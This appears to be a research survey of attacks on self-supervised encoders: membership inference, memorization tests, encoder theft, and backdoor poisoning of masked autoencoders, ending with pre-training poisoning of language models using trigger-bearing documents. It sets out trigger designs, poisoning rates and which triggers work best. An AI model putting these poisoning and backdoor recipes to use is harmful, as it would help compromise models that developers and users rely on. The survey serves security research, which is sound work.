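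| Attack | Dataset and network | Supervised | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | CIFAR100, MobileNetV2 | 93.1% | 62.5% |
| Membership | STL10, ResNet-50 | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| Race | UTKFace, ResNet-18 | 42.2% | 70.1% |

In the race test, always guessing the most common category would be right 42.1% of the time, so the supervised embeddings revealed almost nothing about race.

He and Zhang argue that membership risk is lower because the contrastive model overfits less. On CIFAR100, the supervised model was 68 percentage points more accurate on its training pictures than on new ones, compared with 25 points for the contrastive model. Contrastive training shows the encoder heavily altered views of each picture, which makes memorizing the original less useful. He and Zhang argue that attribute risk is higher because the embeddings contain more information. A network trained only to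 classify gender can discard whatever doesn't help with that task. A contrastive encoder isn't trained for a single task, so it keeps a more detailed description of each face, and an attacker can infer race from it as easily as a developer can infer gender.

The membership result depends on whether the attacker queries the finished classifier or the encoder. He and Zhang attacked the classifier, whose last layer had trained on the same labeled pictures as the encoder. When Liu, Qu and colleagues trained the downstream classifier on other pictures, the same kind of attack did little better than guessing. He and Zhang's 62.5% may therefore reflect the last layer more than the encoder. *EncoderMI* shows that attackers who can query the encoder itself have a better signal, although its encoders had also trained for far longer. He and Zhang also tried giving the classifier several views of each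 picture and combining its outputs, but this did not improve their attack.

He and Zhang tested the attribute attack on faces that the encoder had not trained on, so their result shows little about training data. The people at risk are those whose pictures a user later runs through the encoder and whose embeddings someone else obtains. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, doubt that attribute inference is a relevant measure of privacy because, in earlier research they cite, most of it worked equally well on training and unseen data.

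To reduce attribute leakage, He and Zhang added a second classifier that tries to guess the sensitive attribute during training, and they penalized the encoder when it succeeded. The loss becomes

$$L = L_{\mathrm{contrastive}} - \lambda L_{\mathrm{attribute}}$$

where a low L_attribute means that the second classifier guesses well and λ sets how much this counts. Their method, Talos, lowered the accuracy of race inference from 70.1% to 60.2% without a clear loss in gender classification. But it needs the sensitive attribute of every training picture, a kind of label that self-supervised learning is supposed to do without, and it protects only the attributes that the developer thought of.

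### The déjà vu test

Membership inference determines only whether an example was in the training data. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, asked whether an encoder can also reveal what was in a training photograph. They gave it a crop showing only the background, such as a patch of water, and tried to recover the object in the rest of the picture, such as a black swan.

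A correct answer may come from the background alone, without the encoder having memorized the photograph, since water often surrounds water birds and a basketball court suggests a basketball. Meehan and colleagues therefore split ImageNet into separate parts and trained two encoders the same way, a target model whose training data included the photograph and a reference model whose data did not. For each background crop, they found the 100 pictures with the nearest embeddings in a third, public part and guessed the most common label among them. If both models yield the correct label, such as "black swan", it can be inferred from the background, but if only the target model does, that model has probably memorized the photograph.

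The experiments mainly used VICReg, a method that, like BYOL, pulls views together without using negatives. On the 1% of training photographs where the target model's guess was most confident, it was right nearly 95% of the time. After 1,000 passes over the data, the target model recovered the object and the reference model failed to in more than 15% of the photographs. The reverse happened in under 5%, which must be luck, since the reference model had never trained on them. Subtracting this leaves at least 10% of the training set memorized. Some guesses were more specific than the label. ImageNet has a single class for badgers, but for some photographs of American badgers and some of European badgers, the nearest public pictures all showed the right species.

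Longer training made this much worse. Meehan and colleagues measured the gap between the two models' accuracy on their most confident 20% of guesses, which grew from under 10 points at 250 passes to over 30 at 1,000. The usual check for overfitting, a linear probe's accuracy on training pictures minus its accuracy on new ones, hardly changed, so a developer would not have noticed. Changing the weight of one term in VICReg's loss, or the temperature in SimCLR's, sharply reduced memorization with almost no drop in accuracy.

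These figures come from the projection head, which developers normally discard after training. In VICReg's encoder, which they keep, the gap between the two models nearly vanished. SimCLR's projection head memorized less than VICReg's, but its encoder memorized about as much as its head and much more than VICReg's encoder. Meehan and colleagues could still recover pictures of dams from patches of plain water using SimCLR's encoder alone. Ranking methods by how much their projection heads memorize can therefore mislead someone who downloads only the encoder. An attacker would need the exact background of a training photograph, which Meehan and colleagues acknowledge is harder to obtain than a text prompt for a language model.

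In *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) adapted the test to image-text models like CLIP. They took a training picture's caption, found the public pictures with the nearest embeddings and counted how many objects from the original picture appeared in them. A caption such as "a table full of fruit" might retrieve pictures that, like the original, also contain a jug and candlesticks. They again used a second model, trained on other pairs, to measure how much of this the caption alone would predict. They found significant memorization in models trained on as many as 50 million pairs, including models that performed well on new data. Hiding random words of the captions during training reduced memorization considerably, with a moderate loss in performance.

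*Captured by Captions* (2025) argues that counting objects misses other things a model may memorize, such as how the objects are arranged. It measures memorization directly from the embeddings and, unlike Jayaraman and colleagues, finds that developers can reduce memorization without losing performance. The two papers measure different things, so their findings may not conflict.

### Reconstruction error in masked image modeling

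Masked image modeling hides patches of a picture and trains a network to predict them. It does not train the network to give two views of a picture similar embeddings. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attack Against Masked Image Modeling*, the first membership inference study of this objective, therefore relied on the expectation that a network should rebuild the hidden patches of a training picture more accurately than those of a new one.

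Rebuilding a picture takes a decoder as well as an encoder, and developers often release only the encoder. The attacker trains a shadow encoder and decoder on similar pictures, attaches the shadow decoder to the target encoder and adjusts it to fit. They then hide 75% of a picture's patches, let the combined network rebuild it and measure the error. For the smallest encoder on CIFAR-10, the threshold was 0.0022, so a picture with an error of 0.0018 would count as a training picture and one with 0.0030 would not. The attack was right this often:

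| Encoder | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 72.7% | 69.6% | 68.1% |
| ViT-Large | 307 million | 82.0% | 79.2% | 80.0% |
| ViT-Huge | 632 million | 88.7% | 83.2% | 83.4% |

Li and colleagues also adapted *EncoderMI* to these encoders by comparing embeddings of the same picture under ten different masks. Its accuracy was between 50% and 52%. Another of their baselines, a classifier that takes the encoder's internal features as input, reached 82.6% with the largest encoder on TinyImageNet, almost as high as the new attack. Their conclusion that existing attacks do not extend to masked image modeling is therefore too strong.

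*EncoderMI* only needs to query the encoder, while Li and colleagues assume full access to its weights. The two studies also used different networks, numbers of training pictures and lengths of training, so the 91.4% that *EncoderMI* reports on CIFAR10 does not show that contrastive encoders leak more. In both studies, membership shows up in whatever the training objective rewards, which is similarity between views in *EncoderMI* and accurate reconstruction in Li and colleagues' work.

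They also agree that overfitting helps the attack. Li and colleagues trained very large networks on small datasets for 500 passes. After 100 passes, the attack on the smallest encoder was right only 52% of the time on CIFAR-10. In that setting, hiding more of each picture during training made the attack more accurate, from 52% with a tenth of the patches hidden to 76% with nine tenths. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered the attack's accuracy on the largest encoder from 88.7% to 75.6%. Li and colleagues don't report how dropout affected downstream accuracy.

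The déjà vu test is harder to interpret for masked training. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) reports much higher déjà vu scores for masked autoencoders than for other methods, but lower scores on the paper's own measure of memorization. The researchers suspect that heavy masking teaches the network to link fragments of background with objects, which is what the test measures. Whether masked encoders memorize more than contrastive ones therefore depends on the definition of memorization.

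### Tests on large encoders

Shadow encoders are impractical at the scale of CLIP, which took 18 days to train on hundreds of GPUs. *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models* (2023) uses a simpler signal, the similarity between a picture's embedding and its caption's, which CLIP's training raises for real pairs. The researchers conclude that such models are vulnerable to membership inference. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022), Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues instead test whether a person appeared anywhere in the training data by querying the model with several photographs of that person. They report very high accuracy. Detecting a person is probably easier than detecting one particular photograph, since a well-known person may appear in thousands of training pictures.

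Any test on a web-scale model needs pictures that were certainly not in the training data but otherwise resemble those that were. If the non-members are newer, for instance, an attack can succeed by recognizing newer pictures. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) addresses this with a model built entirely from public data. Its image encoder, from the OpenCLIP project, was trained on 2.3 billion known pairs, and the researchers took non-members from the same period and the same kinds of source as the members. They say the benchmark reveals the limits of membership inference on large vision-language models. A similar problem arises with medical data in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026), which audits contrastive and masked encoders of heart recordings. When nearly everyone in a dataset had been used for training, the researchers had to take non-members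 from other datasets, so an attack might detect differences between the datasets rather than membership.

The déjà vu test had a similar obstacle, since nobody outside a large laboratory can train a second copy of a large model for comparison. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced the reference model with a simple classifier that learns to predict the object directly from the background, which let them test released models for the first time. Those models had memorized some training pictures, but fewer overall than similar models trained on a subset of the data. Meehan and colleagues had found almost no effect of dataset size between 100,000 and 500,000 pictures, so more data may reduce memorization only beyond that range, or the released models may differ in other ways. The new test is better suited to whole models than to single pictures, because different reference models agreed on only about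 40% of the pictures whose object could be predicted from the background.

### Stealing the encoder itself

Some companies keep their encoder private and sell access to its embeddings. An attacker can submit many pictures, record the embeddings and train a copy to reproduce them, much as in distillation. In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this to Google's ImageNet encoder, CLIP and a paid service from Clarifai. The copies worked about as well as the originals and took much less data and computing power than pre-training from scratch. The defenses the researchers tried did not prevent the theft. An attacker can also alter the copy's weights, and so could add a backdoor, as in *BadEncoder*, and publish the result as a free alternative to the private encoder.

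## Do the contrastive results hold for masked image modeling?

In October 2022, Shen and colleagues pointed out that research on backdoors in pre-trained encoders had concentrated on contrastive learning, citing *BadEncoder*, the caption attack of Carlini and Terzis, and the colored-square attack of Saha and colleagues. By then, masked image modeling, which hides parts of a picture and trains a network to predict them, had overtaken contrastive learning on standard benchmarks, but nobody had studied its security systematically. In tests since then, altering a finished encoder has worked about as well as it does with contrastive learning, but putting a small trigger in the pre-training data has usually been much less effective.

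### Rebuilding a picture from a quarter of its patches

The masked autoencoder, or MAE, is a simple and widely used version of the method. It cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 14 × 14 patches, 196 in all, each 16 pixels wide. At every training step it hides a random 75% of them, or 147, and gives the encoder only the other 49. A second network, the decoder, takes the encoder's output and predicts the pixels of the hidden patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three color values per pixel, which makes 768 numbers. If M is the set of hidden patches, x_i the true values of patch i and x̂_i the predicted values, the loss is

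$$L = \frac{1}{147}\sum_{i \in M} \frac{1}{768}\,\lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

A patch in which every predicted value is off by 0.1 has an error of 0.01, and the loss is the average of these errors over the hidden patches. After training, the developer discards the decoder and keeps the encoder, which then receives all 196 patches of each picture.

Other versions predict something more abstract than pixels. The context autoencoder (CAE) predicts tokens, which are codes that a separately trained network assigns to the patches. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, CAE hid 50% of the patches.

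Neither method trains the encoder to match two views of a picture, such as one crop showing the trigger and another showing the dog, so the explanations for contrastive backdoors may not apply. A masked encoder could still learn to link the trigger to the dog. If a colored square appears only on Rottweilers, a visible piece of the square is a clue that the hidden patches contain a dog. The clue probably helps little, though, because some of the 49 visible patches usually show part of the dog already.

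### The masked autoencoder in the colored-square experiments

Shen and colleagues say they were the first to investigate backdoor attacks on masked image modeling. They were the first to study every point of attack, but Saha and colleagues had already tested a masked autoencoder in the June 2022 version of their paper. Saha's group used the same ten pairs of target class and trigger as in their contrastive experiments, and again poisoned about 650 pictures in ImageNet-100. The average number of false positives rose from 13 with a clean encoder to 82 with a poisoned one, out of a possible 4,950. With BYOL it had risen to 1,442.

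The attack had some effect on a few classes. "Gas mask" had the most false positives, 291, and "vacuum cleaner" the fewest, 13. But 291 is only 6% of the available pictures, while with BYOL the attack on the same class produced false positives for 74% of them.

This comparison between the methods is not fair. Saha and colleagues froze the contrastive encoders and trained a linear classifier on 1% of the labels. The masked autoencoder did poorly in that test, so they fine-tuned the whole model on the same labels instead, which may have overwritten part of the backdoor. They gave this and the absence of matched views as two possible reasons for the low count. The architectures also differed, with a vision transformer for the masked autoencoder and small ResNets for the contrastive encoders.

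Tejankar and colleagues later ran tests that help to separate these explanations. They poisoned MoCo v3, a contrastive method, and a masked autoencoder, using the same vision transformer and the same poisoning rate of 0.5%:

| Encoder | Downstream training | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | Linear classifier, 1% of labels | 1,709 |
| MoCo v3 | Whole model, 1% of labels | 686 |
| Masked autoencoder | Whole model, 1% of labels | 98 |
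| Masked autoencoder | Whole model, 10% of labels | 40 |

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in MoCo v3, removing 60% of its false positives. The fine-tuned MoCo v3 still had seven times as many as the masked autoencoder, which suggests that the training objective matters as well. The comparison is flawed, however, because the MoCo v3 figures are averages over ten target classes and the others over four. Tejankar and colleagues also fine-tuned the masked autoencoder for 90 passes over the data, compared with 30 for MoCo v3, and the longer fine-tuning may have erased more of the backdoor. Details of the fine-tuning do affect the result, since adding strong random alterations to the images at this stage reduced the masked autoencoder's false positives from 98 to 63.

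The masked autoencoder's resistance does not make it the safer choice in practice. With 1% of the labels, MoCo v3 protected by Tejankar and colleagues' two defenses, PatchSearch and i-CutMix, had 17 false positives and was 78.2% accurate on clean images, compared with 65.7% for the undefended masked autoencoder. With 10% of the labels, the gap in accuracy nearly closed (84.9% against 84.0%), but the defended MoCo v3 still had fewer false positives.

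### One trigger, then nine

Shen and colleagues avoided the problem of fine-tuning by training only a classifier on top of each encoder. They pre-trained an MAE and a CAE on 20 classes of ImageNet, a subset they call ImageNet20, after pasting a trigger onto pictures of airplanes. A single trigger at a random position, as in the attack of Saha and colleagues, barely worked. They then pasted nine copies of the trigger onto each poisoned picture. The table gives the attack success rate, followed by the clean-encoder baseline:

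| Encoder | Downstream task | One trigger | Nine copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | CIFAR10 | 53.0%, baseline 50.2% | 98.9%, baseline 57.0% |
| MAE | STL10 | 28.9%, baseline 15.1% | 97.7%, baseline 17.5% |
| MAE | CIFAR100 | 19.8%, baseline 4.3% | 19.4%, baseline 1.8% |
| MAE | ImageNet20 | 21.4%, baseline 9.9% | 61.0%, baseline 8.1% |
| CAE | CIFAR10 | 26.6%, baseline 28.3% | 52.0%, baseline 34.5% |
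| CAE | STL10 | 12.5%, baseline 11.7% | 15.7%, baseline 12.5% |
| CAE | CIFAR100 | 8.6%, baseline 6.1% | 14.1%, baseline 9.0% |

The paper's introduction quotes the 98.9% and 97.7%, the two best results in the table. The 98.9% is for CIFAR10, where the clean classifier already labeled more than half of the triggered pictures as airplanes, even though the dataset has ten equally common classes. The poison therefore added about 42 percentage points, compared with 80 on STL10 and 53 on ImageNet20. On CIFAR100, the nine copies did no better than a single one.

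The baselines are not entirely reliable. The paper lists identical baselines for nine copies of the square trigger and for a single copy in the center of the image. A clean classifier's results would probably differ between the two cases, so at least one set of baselines may not match the images used to test the attack.

### Does masking hide the trigger?

Shen and colleagues suggest that a single trigger fails because the training software often hides it. For a trigger that fits inside one patch, the arithmetic supports them. The encoder sees such a trigger with a probability of only 0.25. If there are nine copies in different patches, the probability that it sees at least one is about

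$$1 - 0.75^9 \approx 0.92$$

But the trigger in these experiments was 50 × 50 pixels, according to the paper's appendix. A square of that size touches at least four patches in each direction, or at least 16 in all. The chance that masking hides all 16 is about 0.75¹⁶, or 1%. The encoder therefore saw part of even a single trigger in about 99% of training steps, and on average it saw four of the 16 patches.

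Two other results in the paper also count against the idea that visibility decides the outcome. When Shen and colleagues shrank the nine squares to 30 × 30 pixels, the success rate on STL10 dropped from 97.74% to 25.63%. Nine squares of that size touch at least 36 patches, so the encoder almost always saw part of at least one square. CAE hides only half of each picture, so with nine copies, some of the pattern should have been visible nearly every time, yet the attack hardly beat the baseline on STL10.

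The nine copies may instead work by changing what the network has to rebuild. A single square touches about 16 patches, and on average 12 of the 147 patches in the loss are among them. Nine squares can touch up to 144 patches, of which about 108 are hidden. Most of the prediction task then involves squares, and any copy the encoder can see shows what the hidden ones look like, so keeping track of the pattern becomes very useful to the network. Shen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the number of copies mattered while the position did not. On STL10, a single trigger succeeded 28.88% of the time at a random position, 26.88% on the airplane and 26.66% in the center. On CIFAR10, three copies were enough for 95.97%.

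Extra copies of the trigger help attacks on contrastive learning much less. When Tejankar and colleagues pasted five copies instead of one onto pictures for MoCo v3, the average number of false positives rose from 1,709 to 1,997. A single trigger was already effective, so repeating it helped less.

### Results that depend on the pattern

The nine-copy attack works only with certain triggers. Shen and colleagues tried a plain white square and three of the blurry colored squares that Saha and colleagues had used, which differ only in their colors and layout. These are the results for MAE, again followed by the baselines:

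| Trigger | STL10 | CIFAR10 | ImageNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 7.2%, baseline 13.4% | 26.5%, baseline 34.8% | 1.9%, baseline 6.3% |
| Colored square 10 | 97.7%, baseline 17.5% | 98.9%, baseline 57.0% | 61.0%, baseline 8.1% |
| Colored square 12 | 98.1%, baseline 16.3% | 62.0%, baseline 53.8% | 70.8%, baseline 6.6% |
| Colored square 14 | 62.7%, baseline 19.1% | 0.0%, baseline 57.6% | 0.0%, baseline 8.0% |

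The main results come from square 10, the only one of the four that worked well on all three tasks. The strangest result came from square 14, where the poison had a large but unintended effect. With a clean encoder, the CIFAR10 classifier labeled 57.6% of the triggered pictures as airplanes, but with the poisoned encoder it labeled none of them as airplanes, not even the ones that were.

Shen and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The encoder may have learned to represent all these squares strongly but placed the triggered pictures in different regions of the embedding space. Training a network to rebuild squares encourages it to represent them, but does little to encourage it to place them near airplanes. The class that the triggered pictures end up in could then depend on chance features of the pattern. Very large patches caused a similar collapse in contrastive training, with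 success rates falling to almost zero.

The attack also poisons a large share of the airplane pictures. The main poisoning rate was 4.5%, nine times the rate that Saha and colleagues used. With 20 classes of about 1,300 pictures each, this is only about 1,200 pictures, but it is 90% of the airplanes. A rate of 1.5%, or 30% of the airplanes, still gave a success rate of 95.76% on STL10. The poisoned pictures would be easy to spot, because the nine squares cover about 45% of each one.

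Finally, encoders trained on 20 classes are much weaker than those that developers use. The poisoned MAE scored 62% to 63% on clean STL10 pictures, while the public MAE, trained on all of ImageNet, scores 95%. This could make the single-trigger attack look less effective than it would be in a better encoder. Tejankar and colleagues tracked a backdoor targeting "Rottweiler" during BYOL training. After 20 passes over the data, the classifier was 27% accurate and produced 73 false positives. After 60 passes, it was 53% accurate and produced 3,145. If masked encoders develop in the same way, a poorly trained one would be weak evidence of how a good one would respond. But a larger and more varied dataset would also dilute the poison, and no published experiment repeats the nine-copy attack on the full ImageNet.

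### Triggers that cover the whole picture

If masked encoders resist small trigger patches because each image patch contributes little to the loss, a trigger spread over the whole image should work better. The faint CTRL pattern of Li and colleagues is spread this way, so any 49 patches left visible will all contain some of it.

*ASSET* (2023), a paper about detecting poisoned data, includes a comparison that bears on this. It tested three triggers on SimCLR, MoCo v3, BYOL and a masked autoencoder. These are the results on ImageNet-100 without any defense, where all four methods used the same small vision transformer. For the two patches the paper counts the triggered pictures that the classifier wrongly put in the target class, and for CTRL it gives a success rate:

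| Trigger | SimCLR | MoCo v3 | BYOL | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, clean encoder | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Checkerboard patch | 168 | 67 | 290 | 28 |
| Colored square | 141 | 119 | 263 | 68 |
| CTRL | 25.0% | 23.6% | 40.9% | 30.7% |

On this dataset, both patches had less effect on the masked autoencoder than on any contrastive method, though the colored square still raised its count from 5 to 68. CTRL, whose trigger covers the whole picture, had a higher success rate against the masked autoencoder than against SimCLR or MoCo v3.

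The poisoning rates differed between the triggers. The patches were on half of the target class, while CTRL was on 1% of the whole dataset, which is enough to cover every picture of the target class in a dataset with 100 classes. Some of CTRL's advantage over the patches may come from this difference. Comparisons within a row are not affected, because all four methods had the same poison.

On CIFAR-10, the masked autoencoder resisted the attacks better than the contrastive methods did. The two patches produced 83 and 104 false positives, compared with 70 for a clean encoder and between 374 and 455 for the contrastive methods. CTRL succeeded 15.9% of the time against the masked autoencoder and 39.7% to 61.4% of the time against the contrastive methods, though another table in the paper gives 81.4% for SimCLR. A poisoning rate of 1% covers only a tenth of the target class on CIFAR-10, which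 may be why CTRL did less well against the masked autoencoder there than on ImageNet-100. But CTRL was much more successful against SimCLR and MoCo v3 on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet-100, so it may need to put the trigger on a larger share of the class when attacking a masked autoencoder.

Zhuang, Xia and Li (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Backdoor Attacks on Masked Autoencoders*, reached a similar conclusion about the shape of the trigger. They poisoned the pre-training data of masked autoencoders with several common triggers and tested the encoders on downstream tasks. Triggers that cover the whole image were easier to plant than local ones. Patch size had a large effect, as did the blend ratio, which sets how strongly the attacker mixes a pattern into the image.

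Shen and colleagues' nine squares fit this pattern, since together they form a trigger that covers nearly half of the picture. An attacker poisoning a masked autoencoder would probably do better with a faint trigger like CTRL's, which is also much harder to see.

### Altering a released encoder

An attacker who has the finished encoder does not depend on what the training objective rewards. Shen and colleagues applied *BadEncoder*, which adjusts an encoder's weights so that triggered pictures get embeddings like those of the target class, to the public versions of MAE and CAE. They used 1% of ImageNet as the pool of pictures, a photograph of a truck as the reference image and a white square of 50 × 50 pixels as the trigger:

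| Encoder | Downstream task | Clean accuracy after the attack | Success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | CIFAR10 | 87.6% | 10.0%, 96.5% |
| MAE | STL10 | 94.6% | 10.0%, 99.2% |
| MAE | CIFAR100 | 67.9% | 1.0%, 67.6% |
| CAE | CIFAR10 | 90.1% | 11.7%, 90.0% |
| CAE | STL10 | 93.8% | 10.0%, 95.9% |
| CAE | CIFAR100 | 71.9% | 0.7%, 66.3% |

On the ten-class tasks, these rates are close to those Jia and colleagues obtained with contrastive encoders. The rates on CIFAR100 are lower, which adds to the evidence that tasks with many classes are harder to attack. The white square failed completely as a trigger in the pre-training data, but it works here because the attacker links it directly to the truck.

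The attack lowered CAE's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on CIFAR10 and 5.6 on CIFAR100. MAE's accuracy fell by at most half a point on CIFAR100 and STL10. A smaller trigger was much less effective. At 10 × 10 pixels, the success rate for MAE on CIFAR10 was 36.71%.

Masking offers the user no protection from this attack, because the attacker can switch it off while altering the weights and restore it afterward. *BadEncoder* compares the altered and clean encoders' outputs for the same picture. If masking gives each encoder a different random selection of patches, the two outputs do not correspond, and training on the difference damages the encoder. When Shen and colleagues left masking on, MAE's accuracy on STL10 fell to 47.00% and the attack never succeeded.

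### Poisoning the downstream data

The downstream stage was the easiest to attack. Shen and colleagues poisoned the labeled data used to train the classifier, and the attack succeeded 97.4% to 99.6% of the time on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and STL10 with either encoder. The baselines were 0.7% to 11.7%. Half of the labeled images in these experiments carried the trigger, far more than an attacker could normally poison.

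The attack needed much less on CIFAR10, where 50 poisoned pictures (0.1% of the training set) and a 5 × 5 pixel trigger gave it an 89.37% success rate against MAE. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to how well masked encoders represent pictures and partly to the attacker's access to the labels. The second reason is probably more important, because the classifier learns from pictures that carry both the trigger and the target label, so the encoder only has to preserve some trace of the trigger. Shen and colleagues did not run the same test on a contrastive encoder, so the result gives no reason to think that masked encoders are more vulnerable than contrastive ones at this stage.

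### Detecting the backdoors

Shen and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, STRIP and spectral signatures against the three kinds of attack on MAE. For Neural Cleanse, an index above 2 suggests a backdoor:

| Point of attack | Neural Cleanse, index on CIFAR10 and STL10 | STRIP, triggered pictures missed on CIFAR10 and STL10 | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream data | 2.27 and 2.15 | 0.75% and 7.50% | Works if half of the data is poisoned, fails at 1% |
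| Released encoder | 0.82 and 1.48 | 99.50% and 99.38% | Not applicable |
| Pre-training data, nine copies | 1.57 and 1.97 | 11.00% and 94.06% | Works |

All three tools failed to detect the altered encoder. Neural Cleanse had similarly struggled to detect *BadEncoder* in contrastive encoders. Shen and colleagues suggest that STRIP, which blends each input image with others, fails because the altered encoder maps triggered images so close to the reference image that their blends behave like those of an ordinary truck image.

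Spectral signatures worked on the pre-training data, giving poisoned pictures an average outlier score of 7.51, against 4.31 for clean ones. This result has limited practical use because the method normally needs classes, which ImageNet20 has but a collection scraped from the web does not. The method also failed on the downstream data when only 1% of it was poisoned, a rate at which the attack on CIFAR10 still succeeded 94.67% of the time.

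*ASSET* introduces a detection method designed to work without labels and tests it on masked autoencoders too. The defender needs 1,000 clean pictures. A detector network is trained to lower a loss on these pictures and raise it on suspicious pictures from the collection. The two effects roughly cancel for clean pictures, so pictures that keep a high loss are probably poisoned. In the masked-autoencoder experiments on CIFAR-10, the method found at least 97% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the clean ones. Removing the flagged pictures reduced CTRL's success rate from 15.9% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.7% to 1.7% on ImageNet-100. The method cannot help if the attacker alters the encoder instead, because there are no poisoned pictures to find.

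A defense that compares encoders might cover that case. Chen and colleagues, in their work on the Platonic Defense, measured how closely eight trained models agree about which pictures are similar. A generatively trained encoder agreed substantially with the contrastive ones, while untrained networks barely agreed with one another. If a masked encoder normally agrees with trusted encoders of other kinds, sudden disagreement about one picture could expose a trigger, but the paper does not test the defense on a backdoored masked encoder.

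### Research since 2023

Most newer work on poisoning image encoders still focuses on contrastive learning. Chen and colleagues tested Noisy Alignment on four contrastive methods in 2025, and in 2026 Dai and colleagues compared several attacks on the same four. The 2026 review by Kuniyilh and Machacy covers only contrastive learning. *DEFUSE*, published in August 2026, aims to protect any self-supervised image encoder, but its formal problem statement assumes an encoder trained on matching pairs. Privacy research has gone somewhat further and now includes membership inference attacks designed for masked encoders.

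As a result, the strongest poisoning attacks remain untested on masked encoders. CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment rely on cropping to separate the trigger from an object of the target class. The equivalent in masked training would be a step that hides the whole object but leaves the trigger visible, so that the network has to predict the object from the trigger. Random masking rarely does this. By the same arithmetic as before, it completely hides an object that spans 16 patches only about 1% of the time, and a larger object even less often. These attacks would therefore probably be weaker against a masked autoencoder, unless training hid large connected blocks instead of scattered patches.

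Some recent encoders combine the two objectives. DINOv2, a widely used public encoder from Meta, learns both by matching views of a picture and by predicting the features of hidden patches. No published experiment appears to have poisoned the pre-training of such an encoder. Researchers more often treat DINOv2 as trustworthy, as in *DEFUSE* and the Platonic Defense. Because DINOv2 still learns partly by matching views, attacks that exploit matched views could plausibly work on it despite the masked objective. Its predecessor DINO, which learned only by matching views, had strong backdoors in the tests of the Platonic Defense. It is not known whether the masked half of the training would weaken such a backdoor, and this question matters more for current systems than the results for a pure masked autoencoder do.

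## What is known about poisoning language and diffusion models during pre-training?

The gap that Shen and colleagues identified in October 2022 was in research on images. Language models had long been pre-trained to predict missing or upcoming words, and attacks on that kind of pre-training already existed. The best evidence on poisoning a generative objective has since come from models that write text. In a 2025 study, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every model tested, up to 13 billion parameters. There is less evidence on diffusion models, and most of it concerns attackers who control the training.

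### BadPre and the wrong word

BERT, a language model from 2018, learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them, much as a masked autoencoder predicts hidden patches. *BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) took an already trained BERT and continued this training on English Wikipedia with altered sentences mixed in. Each altered sentence had a rare string such as "cf" or "mn" inserted at a random position, and a random word replaced the correct answer for the hidden word. The model learned to produce poor representations of sentences containing these strings.

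They then fine-tuned the model for ten tasks, as a user who had downloaded it might. On clean text, it scored within about 1% of an untampered BERT on eight of them. When the text contained the trigger, accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive fell from 92.2% to 51.3%, close to guessing, and the score for finding names in text fell from 88.0 to 40.9.

The attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the classifier gives, however. On a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy on triggered pairs fell to 31.6%, and none of the correct answers was "same", so the classifier had apparently called every pair different, a label the attack had not targeted. *UOR* (2023) describes BadPre as disrupting the model rather than activating a particular label, and contrasts it with two attacks, NeuBA and POR, that tie each trigger word to an output representation fixed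 in advance. An attacker with several such triggers can hope that they cover the classes of a later task, but the result still depends on someone else's classifier, as it did with contrastive encoders.

### Aiming at the output

Models of the GPT type predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For a document of T tokens, training lowers

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

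Suppose a poisoned document consists of some ordinary text c, a trigger g and then the text y that the attacker wants the model to write. The last part contributes the terms

$$-\sum_{k}\log p(y_k \mid c, g, y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})$$

Lowering the losses on y's tokens raises the probability that the model writes y after seeing g. If y has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.01, it will almost never write all of y. If training raises each probability to 0.95, it will write all of y about 60% of the time.

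An attacker can poison a language model by writing the desired behavior into the training data, which the model then learns through ordinary training. The behavior can be anything that can be expressed in text, including a false claim or a harmful command. In contrastive training, the attacker instead has to shift an embedding and rely on a later classifier to misclassify it.

The attacker still doesn't control post-training, in which developers turn the raw model into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Many developers then apply direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favor the better of two answers. Either step could weaken or remove the backdoor.

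### 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, altered only the training data. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. The largest models saw 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained three models for each combination, for a total of 72.

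Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic explains in its account of the study that this harmless behavior can be measured directly on a pre-trained model, whereas a backdoor that produces vulnerable code can be measured reliably only after further fine-tuning.

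The researchers had each model continue 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the continuations. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack never worked. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest's.

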